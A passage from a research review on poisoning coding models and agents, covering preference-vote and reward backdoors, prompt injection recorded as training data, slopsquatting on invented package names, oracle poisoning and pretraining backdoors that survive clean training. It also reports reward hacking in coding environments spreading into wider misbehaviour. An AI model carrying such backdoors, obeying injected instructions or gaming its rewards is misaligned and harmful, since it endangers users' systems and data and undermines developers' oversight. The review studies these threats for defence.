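In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) changed a model's weights with an attack that requires only a user account. Companies that offer chatbots often ask users to vote answers up or down and may later train on the votes. This training, called preference tuning, makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The attacker can choose the prompts and the votes but cannot write the answers, so they can only reward what the model produces.

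The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 10 per cent of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. In the code experiment, the poisoned votes favoured programs that fetched data from sensitive services with certificate verification switched off.

After training, 60 per cent of the model's solutions to open-ended coding requests contained the flaw. When the model had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, it picked the insecure one 53 per cent of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

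Hillel and colleagues do not report the rate of insecure solutions before the attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the 60 per cent the votes caused. The starting rate was probably above zero, since ordinary public code sometimes turns the check off. The 53 per cent is close to what random choice would give, though a model with secure habits should not choose at random.

The test requests left out the attacker's special wording, so the habit spread beyond the prompts used to teach it. But the test requests were still for code that fetches data, and the study did not cover other security checks or agents working on whole projects.

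Hillel and colleagues found code easier to teach than the other two things they tried, facts about an imaginary animal and false financial news. In multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that accepted the invented animal rose from 5 per cent to as much as 65 per cent. When asked in an open-ended question what the animal was, the model mostly answered as it had before. In a preliminary test, it took 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, for 16 per cent of open-ended replies to contain false answers.

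Hillel and colleagues argue that it is easier to push a model towards something it can already do than to teach it something new. Code that switches off a certificate check is already familiar to the model, but the name of an attacker's package would be new. If this explanation is right, votes would be a poor way to teach the model that name, though Hillel and colleagues did not test package names.

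With the false news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones were enough for the model to choose the false headline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without any poison. This suggests that a large volume of honest feedback would not stop a determined user from influencing the model, at least on multiple-choice questions. However, a second common method of preference tuning produced much weaker results for the imaginary animal, about 11 per cent in multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent in open-ended ones. The researchers describe the two methods as comparable, which seems to understate the difference.

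### Poisoned problems with an honest checker

In preference tuning, the attacker influences training by casting votes. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker can also influence reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without altering the automatic check that grades answers. Their attacker only adds problems to the training set, as the publisher of a dataset could.

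The researchers used GRPO, the method whose reward formula appeared earlier, to train five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. About 200 poisoned problems, alongside 8,000 to 13,000 ordinary ones in mathematics, science or programming, were enough to plant a backdoor that made a model answer dangerous requests it would normally refuse. The backdoor had nothing to do with insecure code, but the training changed the models' weights through the reward alone.

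When the trigger was present, the models trained on programming problems gave harmful answers 62.8 to 76.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 64.3 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for a copy trained only on the clean problems. The two copies had similar programming scores, 40.9 per cent for the poisoned one and 41.3 per cent for the clean one, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the poisoning. Changing the amount of clean data made little difference as long as the number of poisoned problems stayed the same.

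The backdoor planted through rewards also spread further than one planted by fine-tuning on example answers. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 200 poisoned samples for each. On kinds of harmful request that were absent from the poisoned data, the model trained through rewards complied 81.9 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 38.9 per cent. The researchers think fine-tuning makes a model memorise particular answers, while rewards strengthen a broader tendency the model already had.

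This is the best evidence that poisoned tasks can get past a checker that works correctly, but it falls short of showing a coding assistant that endangers its own users. The attacker supplies the trigger, as in a classic backdoor attack, and the programming problems came from contests and practice sites rather than repositories. Guo and colleagues add that their triggers are long, which makes them easier to detect, and that the current method works only for this type of backdoor.

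### Trajectories recorded in a hostile environment

Developers also fine-tune smaller models on the trajectories of a strong "teacher" agent. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned this step for agents that handle customer requests with software tools or navigate websites. None of these agents wrote code. The planted behaviour was to send a user's private information to the attacker's server when a trigger was present. The success rate is the share of test tasks with the trigger in which the agent did so.

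In the simplest version, the attacker supplies some of the trajectories. With 100 poisoned samples added to about 4,000 clean ones, a 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 97 per cent of the customer-service tasks. With 80 poisoned samples, it did so in only 1 per cent, so a small change in the number of poisoned samples can determine whether a model learns a backdoor.

The other version matters more for repositories, because the attacker never edits the dataset directly. Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden instructions in a tool's output or a web page that the teacher agent would read while it worked. This is ordinary prompt injection, and its effect would normally end with the session. But the teacher followed the instructions, and the system recorded its actions as training data for the student, so an attack that begins in one model's context can change another model's weights.

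At test time, the student saw the same hidden instructions. Fine-tuning had raised the share of customer-service tasks in which it obeyed them from 17 to 100 per cent, and the share of web tasks from 41 to about 92 per cent. The student had learned to follow one particular injected text more reliably, which is worse than a single injection but narrower than a general habit. The experiment gives no evidence that it would leak data without that text.

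In the web experiment, other models had labelled the trajectories and kept only those that seemed sensible, but enough poisoned ones got through for the attack to work. The researchers also tried four off-the-shelf safety filters on the data. On the web data, the best filter caught 69 per cent of the poisoned samples with no false alarms, but it caught only about 10 per cent in the customer-service data.

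Later training on clean tasks did little to remove the attack. Boisvert and colleagues further trained a model poisoned with supplied trajectories, using reinforcement learning on 200 clean customer-service tasks. Its completion rate on the test tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the attack's success rate went from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so training never penalised the behaviour it set off.

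A coding agent that reads files in public repositories while its work is recorded for training is in a similar position to the teacher. No one has tested whether the attack would also work on such an agent. Recorded coding attempts usually have to pass a project's tests before anyone trains on them, but this would exclude a poisoned recording only if the unwanted action made the tests fail.

### The nearest test with coding agents

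In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents built on two recent open models. Their attacker, like the one in *Poison with Style*, fine-tunes a model and then publishes it. The owner of a repository could not do this to someone else's model.

When the agent reads something that contains the trigger, such as the results of a project search, the model issues a command chosen by the attacker and the agent software runs it. The command might steal data, change files or destroy the user's work. The attack succeeded in up to 96.2 per cent of cases where the trigger was present, meaning that the model issued the command in a form the software accepted. The researchers tested three agent programs and could make the backdoor work across them or in only one.

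Rewards play a secondary role. The poisoned fine-tuning planted the backdoor but also made the model worse at programming. A short round of reinforcement learning then restored its skill without removing the backdoor. An optional step adjusts the reward to tune the backdoor, but only an attacker who runs the training can do this.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which researchers trained a coding model by reinforcement learning on an outsider's poisoned tests or bug reports and then checked its work on other projects. Such an experiment would need clean and poisoned versions of the same repository tasks, a realistic share of poison, and a separate measure of security at the end. Roesner and Kohno had both versions of the tasks and a separate measure of security, but they did not train the model.

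### Leaky tests without an attacker

Two studies of accidental flaws in the reward give some idea of what to expect, though they seem at first to disagree. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which Rajan cites in the audit of training environments, is the more reassuring one. It is a preregistered experiment, meaning the researcher fixed the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data.

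The researcher trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 short problems from MBPP. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a different set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was identical, and the researcher repeated the comparison five times with different random seeds.

The original tests rewarded a good deal of faulty code. On the problems that a check before training had marked as leaky, 45.9 per cent of the rewarded answers failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the other problems. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the larger set confirmed that nearly half were wrong. Most of the rest had failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the larger test set. In about 12 per cent of the groups in which any answer passed the original tests,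 every passing answer failed the larger set, so the group formula encouraged only code that had failed the stricter check.

Yet the model trained on the original tests was hardly any worse on new problems. After 400 training steps, the copy trained with the better tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points, and the true gap was below 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. For two other small models, the gap also stayed within the 1.5-point limit that the researcher had set in advance. The share of rewarded answers that were faulty did not grow during training, and the models had made much the same mistakes before training. The leaky tests seem to have let existing errors through without teaching new ones.

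The one hint of harm comes from a comparison the researcher had not planned. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, the copy with the better tests was ahead by 1.60 points. The result did not clearly recur in the other two models.

The less reassuring study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic. According to Rajan's summary, it found that reward hacking learned in production coding environments can lead to wider misbehaviour. If that is right, a flawed reward can affect a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks on which the model exploited it.

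The two findings are compatible, because the models were learning different things. The wrong MBPP programs read like honest attempts with a bug, whereas the models in Anthropic's study had learned to cheat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* says that its design does not test this difference. A patch that carelessly deletes a safeguard is closer to the first case. A task that can be passed only by switching off a protection is harder to classify, because the model may well recognise what it is doing, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it objected to its own instruction.

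The small MBPP result is also limited evidence. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and larger models or longer runs may behave differently. The scores also count correct answers to short exercises, most of which contain no security check to drop, so a model could leave out certificate checks more often than before and still get the same score.

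## Invented package names and the attackers who register them

A model can direct users to an attacker's software even if nobody has tampered with its training. Language models sometimes name packages that do not exist, a mistake known as package hallucination, and package registries let almost anyone claim an unused name. An attacker can therefore publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent and wait for someone to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) credit the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, who coined it in April 2025 from "AI slop" and "typosquatting".

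In slopsquatting, the attacker never touches the training data, so it is not data poisoning. But some training methods use the registry to decide which package names are correct, and with those methods an attacker's registration could change what a model learns.

### From an invented name to an installed package

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a script that reads tide tables and draws a chart. The model's answer starts with a command to install a package whose name combines the two jobs, but no such package exists. Normally the command fails, and the programmer looks for another package or asks the model again.

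*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker first questions one or more models, notes which packages they invent, and publishes malicious code under one of those names. Later, a programmer who has had no contact with the attacker asks a similar question and gets the same name. Because the package now exists, the install command works, and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine.

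Once an attacker registers the invented name, installing the package no longer produces the error message that was the programmer's main protection. An agent loses the same protection, because it can search for the right package after a failed installation but has no obvious reason to look again after a successful one.

Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's uploads. Churilov spent about $1,160 on model fees to question five models on a large scale, so the cost would not deter many attackers. Attackers also don't need access to the model's developer or the victim's computer.

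Two older attacks also exploit package names. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a slight misspelling of a popular package's name and relies on people to mistype it. In dependency confusion, which the security researcher Alex Birsan made widely known in 2021, the attacker learns the name of a company's private package and publishes a public one with the same name. The company's installation tool may then fetch the public package without anyone noticing. Slopsquatting requires neither a typing error nor a leaked name, because the model supplies the wrong name and the programmer copies it.

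### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (2025), by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, was the first large study of how often coding models invent package names. The researchers had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81 per cent of those names were each produced by only one model.

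Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. About half of the nearly 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions came from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and a language model wrote the rest. The November 2026 version of the study replaces all figures from earlier versions, which relied on outdated package lists.

Invented packages are hard to count, partly because many Python packages have two names. A program that uses Beautiful Soup, a library for reading web pages, imports it as "bs4", but the package is called "beautifulsoup4". A check that requires the two names to match can flag correct code as a hallucination. In the new version, Churilov removed the import names of real packages where a published list identified them. Churilov counted the remaining names as absent only if two separate checks of the live registry failed to find them, in two rounds at least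 12 hours apart. A package that first appeared after a model had named it still counted as invented.

These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The table gives the results as a share of all the packages the model named and as a share of all its answers.

| Model | Invented share of packages named | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
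| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini ranks last by one measure and first by the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the questions, and an answer without code cannot include a package name.

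Commercial models had hardly improved in two years. All five rates fall between the earlier study's best, GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 per cent, and its average for commercial models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the group, did far better than the earlier average for open models, but Churilov chose to test leading models and warns that smaller ones may still perform as badly as before. All four companies have since released newer models, which these figures do not cover.

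The rates also depend heavily on the questions. In Churilov's data, between 2.3 and 3.1 per cent of the packages named in answers to Stack Overflow questions were invented, compared with 4.8 to 5.4 per cent in answers to questions written by a language model. Hillah and colleagues tested six models on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a standard set of Python exercises, and found a rate close to zero after allowing for import names. They describe slopsquatting as a "tail-risk problem" arising mostly in unusual requests.

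Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. They wrote 300 requests, gave the model two attempts at each, and used a detector to flag doubtful packages in its answers. The model never failed both attempts at a data-engineering task, but it did so on 73 per cent of the requests in the most misleading group. Some of those requests asked for packages that do not exist or were worded to make the model invent one.

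"Tail risk" is probably a fair description for a programmer doing routine work with well-known libraries, but it should reassure a company less if its agents write code all day. Even the Stack Overflow questions, which came from real programmers, led to invented names at a rate well above zero. Some of the remaining gap may come from how inventions were counted. Churilov's list covers only about 1,157 import names, so a few correct but obscure imports were probably counted as inventions. But the study also missed some kinds of installation command, which would make its figures too low.

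### Names that several models share

An invented name is most useful to an attacker if models produce it repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Earlier versions of the study reported 127, which still appears in, for example, an article by Daniel Vaughan (2026). The old list included 26 names that came from correct import statements.

The 104 names that all the models invented are fewer than one in 20 of the 2,282 different invented names, but they make up 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or about 42 per cent. Each of the 104 appeared on average only about 26 times in nearly 200,000 answers. An attacker who registered one could expect it to come up roughly once in 7,700 answers to questions like these, which is rare for any one programmer but not for a model with millions of users.

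Attackers can register only some of these names. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, and only that organisation can publish under it. Churilov sent the earlier list to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket. Under PyPI's rules, which include a list of prohibited names, 41 of the PyPI names could still be registered, and Socket judged that an outsider could claim 12 of the 18 npm names. Churilov has not repeated this estimate for the revised list.

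Churilov suggests two reasons why models from four companies would invent the same package names. Public tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and models trained on the same text could all learn that name. Models may also apply a naming convention too widely. More than half of the shared names (54) are one character away from a real package, which fits either explanation.

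The first explanation is the most relevant to poisoned training data, because it would mean that models already learn wrong package names from public text that nobody wrote as an attack. However, Churilov did not trace any of the names to particular training documents. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini also shared far more invented names than any other pair of models, and Churilov could not determine why.

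### Registrations and malware

Churilov could check whether attackers use lists of invented names by comparing names published by mistake with the other invented names, which had never been public. The full list of shared names went into the study's public code repository on April 30, 2026, a day after the disclosure to PyPI and Socket. It stayed available there or in an open archive until November 7. The plan for the comparison was fixed before the registries were checked.

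Publishing the names had no visible effect on how often they were registered. Over about six months, one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones were registered, or about 1 per cent of each. For a closer comparison, Churilov matched the shared names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 shared names in this comparison had been registered, while two of the 101 names invented by four models had.

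Because these groups are small, the study would probably have missed any increase in registrations smaller than about tenfold, from 1 to 10.5 per cent. Few people may have seen the list, since the archive recorded only 20 downloads. The result therefore does not show that publishing such names is safe.

Most of the 25 registrations remain unexplained. One contained malware, which npm has removed. The only one from the published list was an empty package, and the publisher of another described it as a reserved name. The other 22 contain files that Churilov did not inspect. Researchers and defenders also register such names, and a legitimate developer might have thought of the same obvious name.

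Some of the names the models suggested had also been used earlier for malware. Churilov found at least 23 such names in the models' answers, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI. The models still recommended them after the registries had removed the malicious packages. npm had put its own placeholders under its 13 names, so anyone who installs one of those today should get something harmless.

This is the clearest evidence that models' suggestions and real malware overlap, but it does not show that anyone installed malware because a model recommended it. Churilov did not count victims, and people could have found the same packages through a typing error or a misleading web page.

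A name's presence in the registry is weak evidence that the package is safe, or even that it is the one the model meant. Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinations, and in about half of them the name was already on PyPI. It flagged those mentions because the packages had few listed maintainers or no link to a code repository. A tool that checks only whether a name exists would have accepted them.

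Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats or poor-quality lookalikes, but they did not confirm that any were malicious. Their total also exaggerates the problem, because 40 per cent of the flags on existing packages concerned one name that Python programs correctly use to import a popular image library. Churilov's rules would not count such an import as a hallucination. Hillah and colleagues were more cautious about a similar result. In 100 requests about obscure or imaginary libraries, their detector raised ten extra warnings, all caused by two recently registered packages with no named author. They said that both might be honest projects at an early stage.

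### Harmless tests with agents

In most of the known cases where tools or people installed an invented package, researchers had registered the name themselves as a demonstration and put nothing harmful in the package. In an early demonstration, the security researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package on PyPI under a name that models had invented. It had over 30,000 downloads within three months, according to DZone, a site for software developers. Alibaba had copied the incorrect installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

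Download counts are a poor measure of how many people a package reached, because automated systems also download new packages to copy and scan them. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido had a chance to separate these automated downloads from downloads by people. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen found references in 237 GitHub repositories to react-codeshift, an npm package that had never been published. The name looks like a blend of two real tools for updating code, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen registered it with a harmless placeholder and watched the downloads.

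Eriksen traced the references to a single change from October 2025 that added 47 "skills" to a public repository. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. A language model wrote these skills, apparently without human review, and at least two included instructions to run react-codeshift with npx, a tool that downloads a package and runs it in one step. About 100 of the other repositories were direct copies that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

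The placeholder was downloaded about 74 times on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to automated copying and scanning. Downloads of other unused names then fall to zero, but this one was downloaded 12 more times over the next five days. Eriksen believes these downloads came from agents following the skill. That is plausible, but download statistics alone don't rule out a curious person or a late scanner. The numbers were also tiny, and none of the repositories was a major project.

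Like prompt injection, a skill does not change the underlying model. But the react-codeshift case shows how one model's mistake can become a fixed instruction for many agents, even those built on models that would never have invented the package name.

A larger test involved llms.txt files, which many websites now provide to guide AI agents. Researchers checked 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. The files on 120 of the sites, about 2 per cent, referred to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that sent them a signal when someone installed them.

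Within an hour, the researchers received a signal from inside a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The agents involved included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes from Nous Research. These signals are stronger evidence than a download count because the researchers' code had run on company machines. The packages did no damage, but malware installed in the same way would have had the same access.

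These cases were not all slopsquatting. TechRadar points out that a reference to an unregistered package can also come from a copying error or a renamed project. An agent that treats documentation as a list of commands will install the package however the mistake arose.

Other things that agents fetch by name, such as repositories, have the same weakness. Models often get the address of a popular new repository wrong because it became popular after their training. In controlled tests, several widely used coding agents fetched whatever they found at the wrong address and followed the instructions it contained. This is a form of prompt injection in which the model's own mistake leads the agent to the malicious text.

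An attacker who can put a skill on the victim's machine can choose the package, instead of waiting for a model to invent a suitable name as in ordinary slopsquatting. Vaughan describes an attack from May 2026 called Dependency Steering, in which Liu and colleagues used a malicious skill to direct an agent's choice of packages. The preference is in the skill file, so it affects only agents that load the file.

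### When the registry decides what is correct

The most specific published warning that a model itself could learn to prefer an attacker's package comes from *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026), a paper about preventing hallucinations. The paper introduces adaptive unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop inventing packages. The method needs no human labels because a program checks each package the model names against a saved copy of the PyPI index, and the result determines how training treats the name.

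The method divides the model's output into three parts: names that exist, names that do not, and everything else. Each part has its own term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = 1.00 × L_valid + 1.25 × L_invented + 1.00 × L_other

For a valid name to which the model gives probability p, the loss is −log p, treating the name as a single token for simplicity. This falls as p rises, so training makes the name more likely. For an invented name, the loss is

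log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the name and β is a positive setting that controls how strongly the method suppresses it. The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, and approaches zero as p falls, so training makes the name less likely. The third term keeps the rest of the code close to what the model wrote before. When Spracklen and colleagues first left it out, the model's programming ability deteriorated badly.

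Training started with 20 programming requests known to produce invented packages. The model answered each one several times, the program labelled the packages, and the model trained on the labelled answers. The requests were also reworded during training so that the model would not merely learn to avoid mistakes on the original 20.

On 40 new versions of the requests, the share of packages that were invented fell from 21.2 to 2.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, and from 27.8 to 6.1 per cent for a 16-billion-parameter model from the same family. The starting rates are high because the researchers chose difficult requests. The smaller model's average score on programming tests rose from 67.0 to 68.6 per cent, while the larger model's fell from 77.4 to 73.2 per cent.

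The method changes which packages the model is likely to suggest. In one example, when asked for a web framework, the model initially gave the highest probabilities to two packages that do not exist. During training, those probabilities fell towards zero, while those of two names on PyPI, uvicorn and wsgiref, rose from almost nothing to near certainty. Spracklen and colleagues present this as a success. It clearly is one for uvicorn, but wsgiref is a module that comes with Python, so programmers don't need to install it. It counted as correct because PyPI also has an entry with that name.

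An attacker could exploit the same rule, a risk that Spracklen and colleagues call "oracle poisoning" (the oracle is the check that training relies on for the right answer). If the attacker registers an invented name before the developer saves a copy of the index, the program finds the name and labels it valid. The loss for that name is then −log p instead of the term that would have suppressed it, so training would make the model more likely to recommend the name. If the model gives the name a probability of 0.2, for example, the loss is about 1.61, and training can reduce it to 0.11 by raising the probability to 0.9.

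Nothing in the training process would reveal the error, because the attacker's package now exists and the measured hallucination rate would fall as expected. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend using a copy of the registry audited for such registrations. A copy from before the attacker registered the name would also exclude it, but the method would then suppress genuine packages published since.

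They did not test the attack, but Churilov's registration data give a rough idea of how often the conditions for it arise. If a developer had used the live registries of November 2026 to correct the five models, 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented in April would have counted as valid. At least one of those 25 packages had contained malware. npm had since replaced it with a placeholder, but a developer who treated the placeholder as an ordinary package would still have reinforced the models' use of the name.

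Oracle poisoning also gives the attacker limited control. It reinforces only names that the model already produces, so the attacker can exploit an existing mistake but cannot introduce a new name. The attack affects only developers who train models with this kind of check. The experiments tested two open models and no commercial assistant.

### Teaching a model an attacker's package

None of these studies shows that reinforcement learning on repositories has made a model favor an attacker's package. The registrations exploited mistakes the models already made, and the skills changed only what agents read. Oracle poisoning is a risk raised about a different kind of training, and it has not been tested.

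Repository tasks would probably be a less direct way to create such a preference. Their reward is based on test results, not on the package registry. Most of the tasks are repairs to existing code in a prepared container, so the model seldom has to choose a package. Even when an agent installs extra software, that choice may be a small part of what the reward reinforces.

Still, tests can show that a package installs and that the program works, but, like the registry check, they can't show whether the package's publisher is trustworthy. A malicious package that does its advertised job would pass the same tests as an honest one. These studies leave open whether this could give a model a lasting preference for such packages.

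Models could also learn invented package names from public text. Anyone who collected code from GitHub in early 2026 could have picked up the react-codeshift instruction many times, and a model trained on that code might have learned that the package was a normal tool for the job. In this case the name belongs to Eriksen's harmless placeholder. Filters that remove near-copies, like those used for UltraData-Code, would probably have discarded most of the 237 versions, since nearly all were copies of the same files. No one appears to have traced the name into a later model's training data or suggestions.

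Churilov's data cannot separate two explanations for the 23 names with a history of malware. The models may already have learned to recommend these packages by reading about them while they were still available. Or the models and the attackers may have arrived at the same names independently, because attackers choose names that sound like something a programmer would want, and models invent names in much the same way. A useful test would compare models whose training data ended before and after a malicious package appeared.

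Models can invent web addresses as well as package names. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns of "phantom squatting", in which an attacker registers an address that a model has invented. A coding assistant might present such an address as the official access point for an online service, and a developer might build it into a finished program. The program would then send its data to the attacker every time it ran, and there would be no suspicious package to find. But inventing an address is a different mistake from repeating a malicious one learned from the web, so evidence that models invent addresses does not show how often they repeat malicious ones.

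If a model learned an attacker's package, removing the package from the registry would not remove its name from the model. The malware behind the 23 names was already gone when Churilov prompted the models, but they still suggested the names.

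## Whether later training removes what was planted

A behaviour planted in scraped text affects a coding agent only if it survives the clean training that turns the model into an agent. In that training, the developer uses example answers, preferences and rewarded tasks, any of which could overwrite what the attacker planted. Hu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they poisoned pretraining text and tracked the effect through every later stage. Other studies either trained the model only as far as a chatbot or planted the behaviour after pretraining.

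### From web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which came from the simulated attacker. The roughly half a million poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose, scattered at random through the data. The attacker knew nothing about the later training and could not influence it.

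That later training was clean. It began with about 144,000 example answers, nearly half of them about shell commands (typed instructions to a computer). It then moved to preference tuning on about 9,400 pairs of answers about safety, and then to reinforcement learning on 200 short, automatically checked shell tasks.

The planted behaviour was to issue a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, much as in prompt injection. The other was ordinary text that the attacker's targets naturally use in their requests, so the attacker does not have to do anything once the model is in use.

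They tested each model on about 1,000 new prompts per trigger, with 32 tries at each prompt. The table gives the results after all the clean training, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary text, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
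| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The "at least once" columns count a prompt as a success if any of its 32 answers contains the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues prefer this measure because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The single-try rate is the chance that one encounter produces the command, which is closer to what an individual user would want to know.

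One rate can't be worked out from the other. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command, the share that did so at least once would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

For the rare string at 4 billion parameters, p is 0.018 and the formula gives 44 per cent, but the measured figure is 10.5 per cent, so the successes must have been concentrated in a few prompts. About nine prompts in ten never produced the command, while the rest produced it in roughly one try in six.

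The clean training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's "at least once" rate was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference tuning and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. With the rare string, the rates were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 per cent. Fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. After pretraining, the rate for ordinary text had averaged 30.2 per cent, because the model had not yet learned the format of an assistant's answers.

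The controls leave little doubt that the poison was the cause. Models that went through the same training without any poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. After the clean training, the poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of shell requests, and produced it in at most 0.06 per cent of answers on versions of the rare-string tasks without the trigger.

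Benchmark scores did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on five general tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. At the end of training, the poisoned models produced exactly the expected shell command 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for the clean model.

Those last scores also show how limited these agents were. Each task called for a single reply, not a long session of editing a project and running its tests. Reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, while Xiaomi used 1,568 for every update of its model.

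### How much poison it takes

Hu and colleagues also tested a lower poisoning rate, using the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare-string trigger. At 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4 per cent of prompts, and the single-try rate was 0.07 per cent. Without the trigger, the rate on the same tasks was zero, so a trace of the backdoor had survived.

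This result came from one training run, and a dose 20 times larger gave a lower one, 0.8 per cent. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to chance. In the same series, the full dose of 0.1 per cent gave a result of 20.0 per cent.

The ordinary-text trigger did far better at the full dose but has not been shown to work at a low one. With 2,500 documents, it had no effect on the finished 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and nobody tested that number on the 4-billion-parameter model. The 92.7 per cent figure therefore depends on an attacker supplying one token in every thousand. In the cleaned version of The Stack v3, that would be about 4.9 billion tokens, far more than the owner of an ordinary repository could contribute.

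*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text.

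Planting a backdoor that made the model write gibberish took 250 documents at every model size, and 100 were not enough. The number stayed the same even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest training set, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a similar pattern. A backdoor that switched the language of the answer worked more than 80 per cent of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

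This finding suggests that a small attacker can affect a model even when its training set is huge, but it doesn't show that 250 documents could corrupt a coding agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish is much simpler than making it steal data, and that the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five of their own runs, including one with a 4-billion-parameter model, and the finished agents never produced the command.

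The results differ for two obvious reasons. Learning to produce a specific command in a specific situation is harder than learning to produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also measured their gibberish backdoor before any fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after three more stages of training.

Hu and colleagues' results do not show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for an agent. One model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 rare-string documents, reached 20.8 per cent on the "at least once" measure. Models of that size trained on a larger dataset with ten times as many poisoned documents averaged 4.0 per cent. Runs that differed only by chance also gave very different results, so a single run at a low dose is weak evidence either way.

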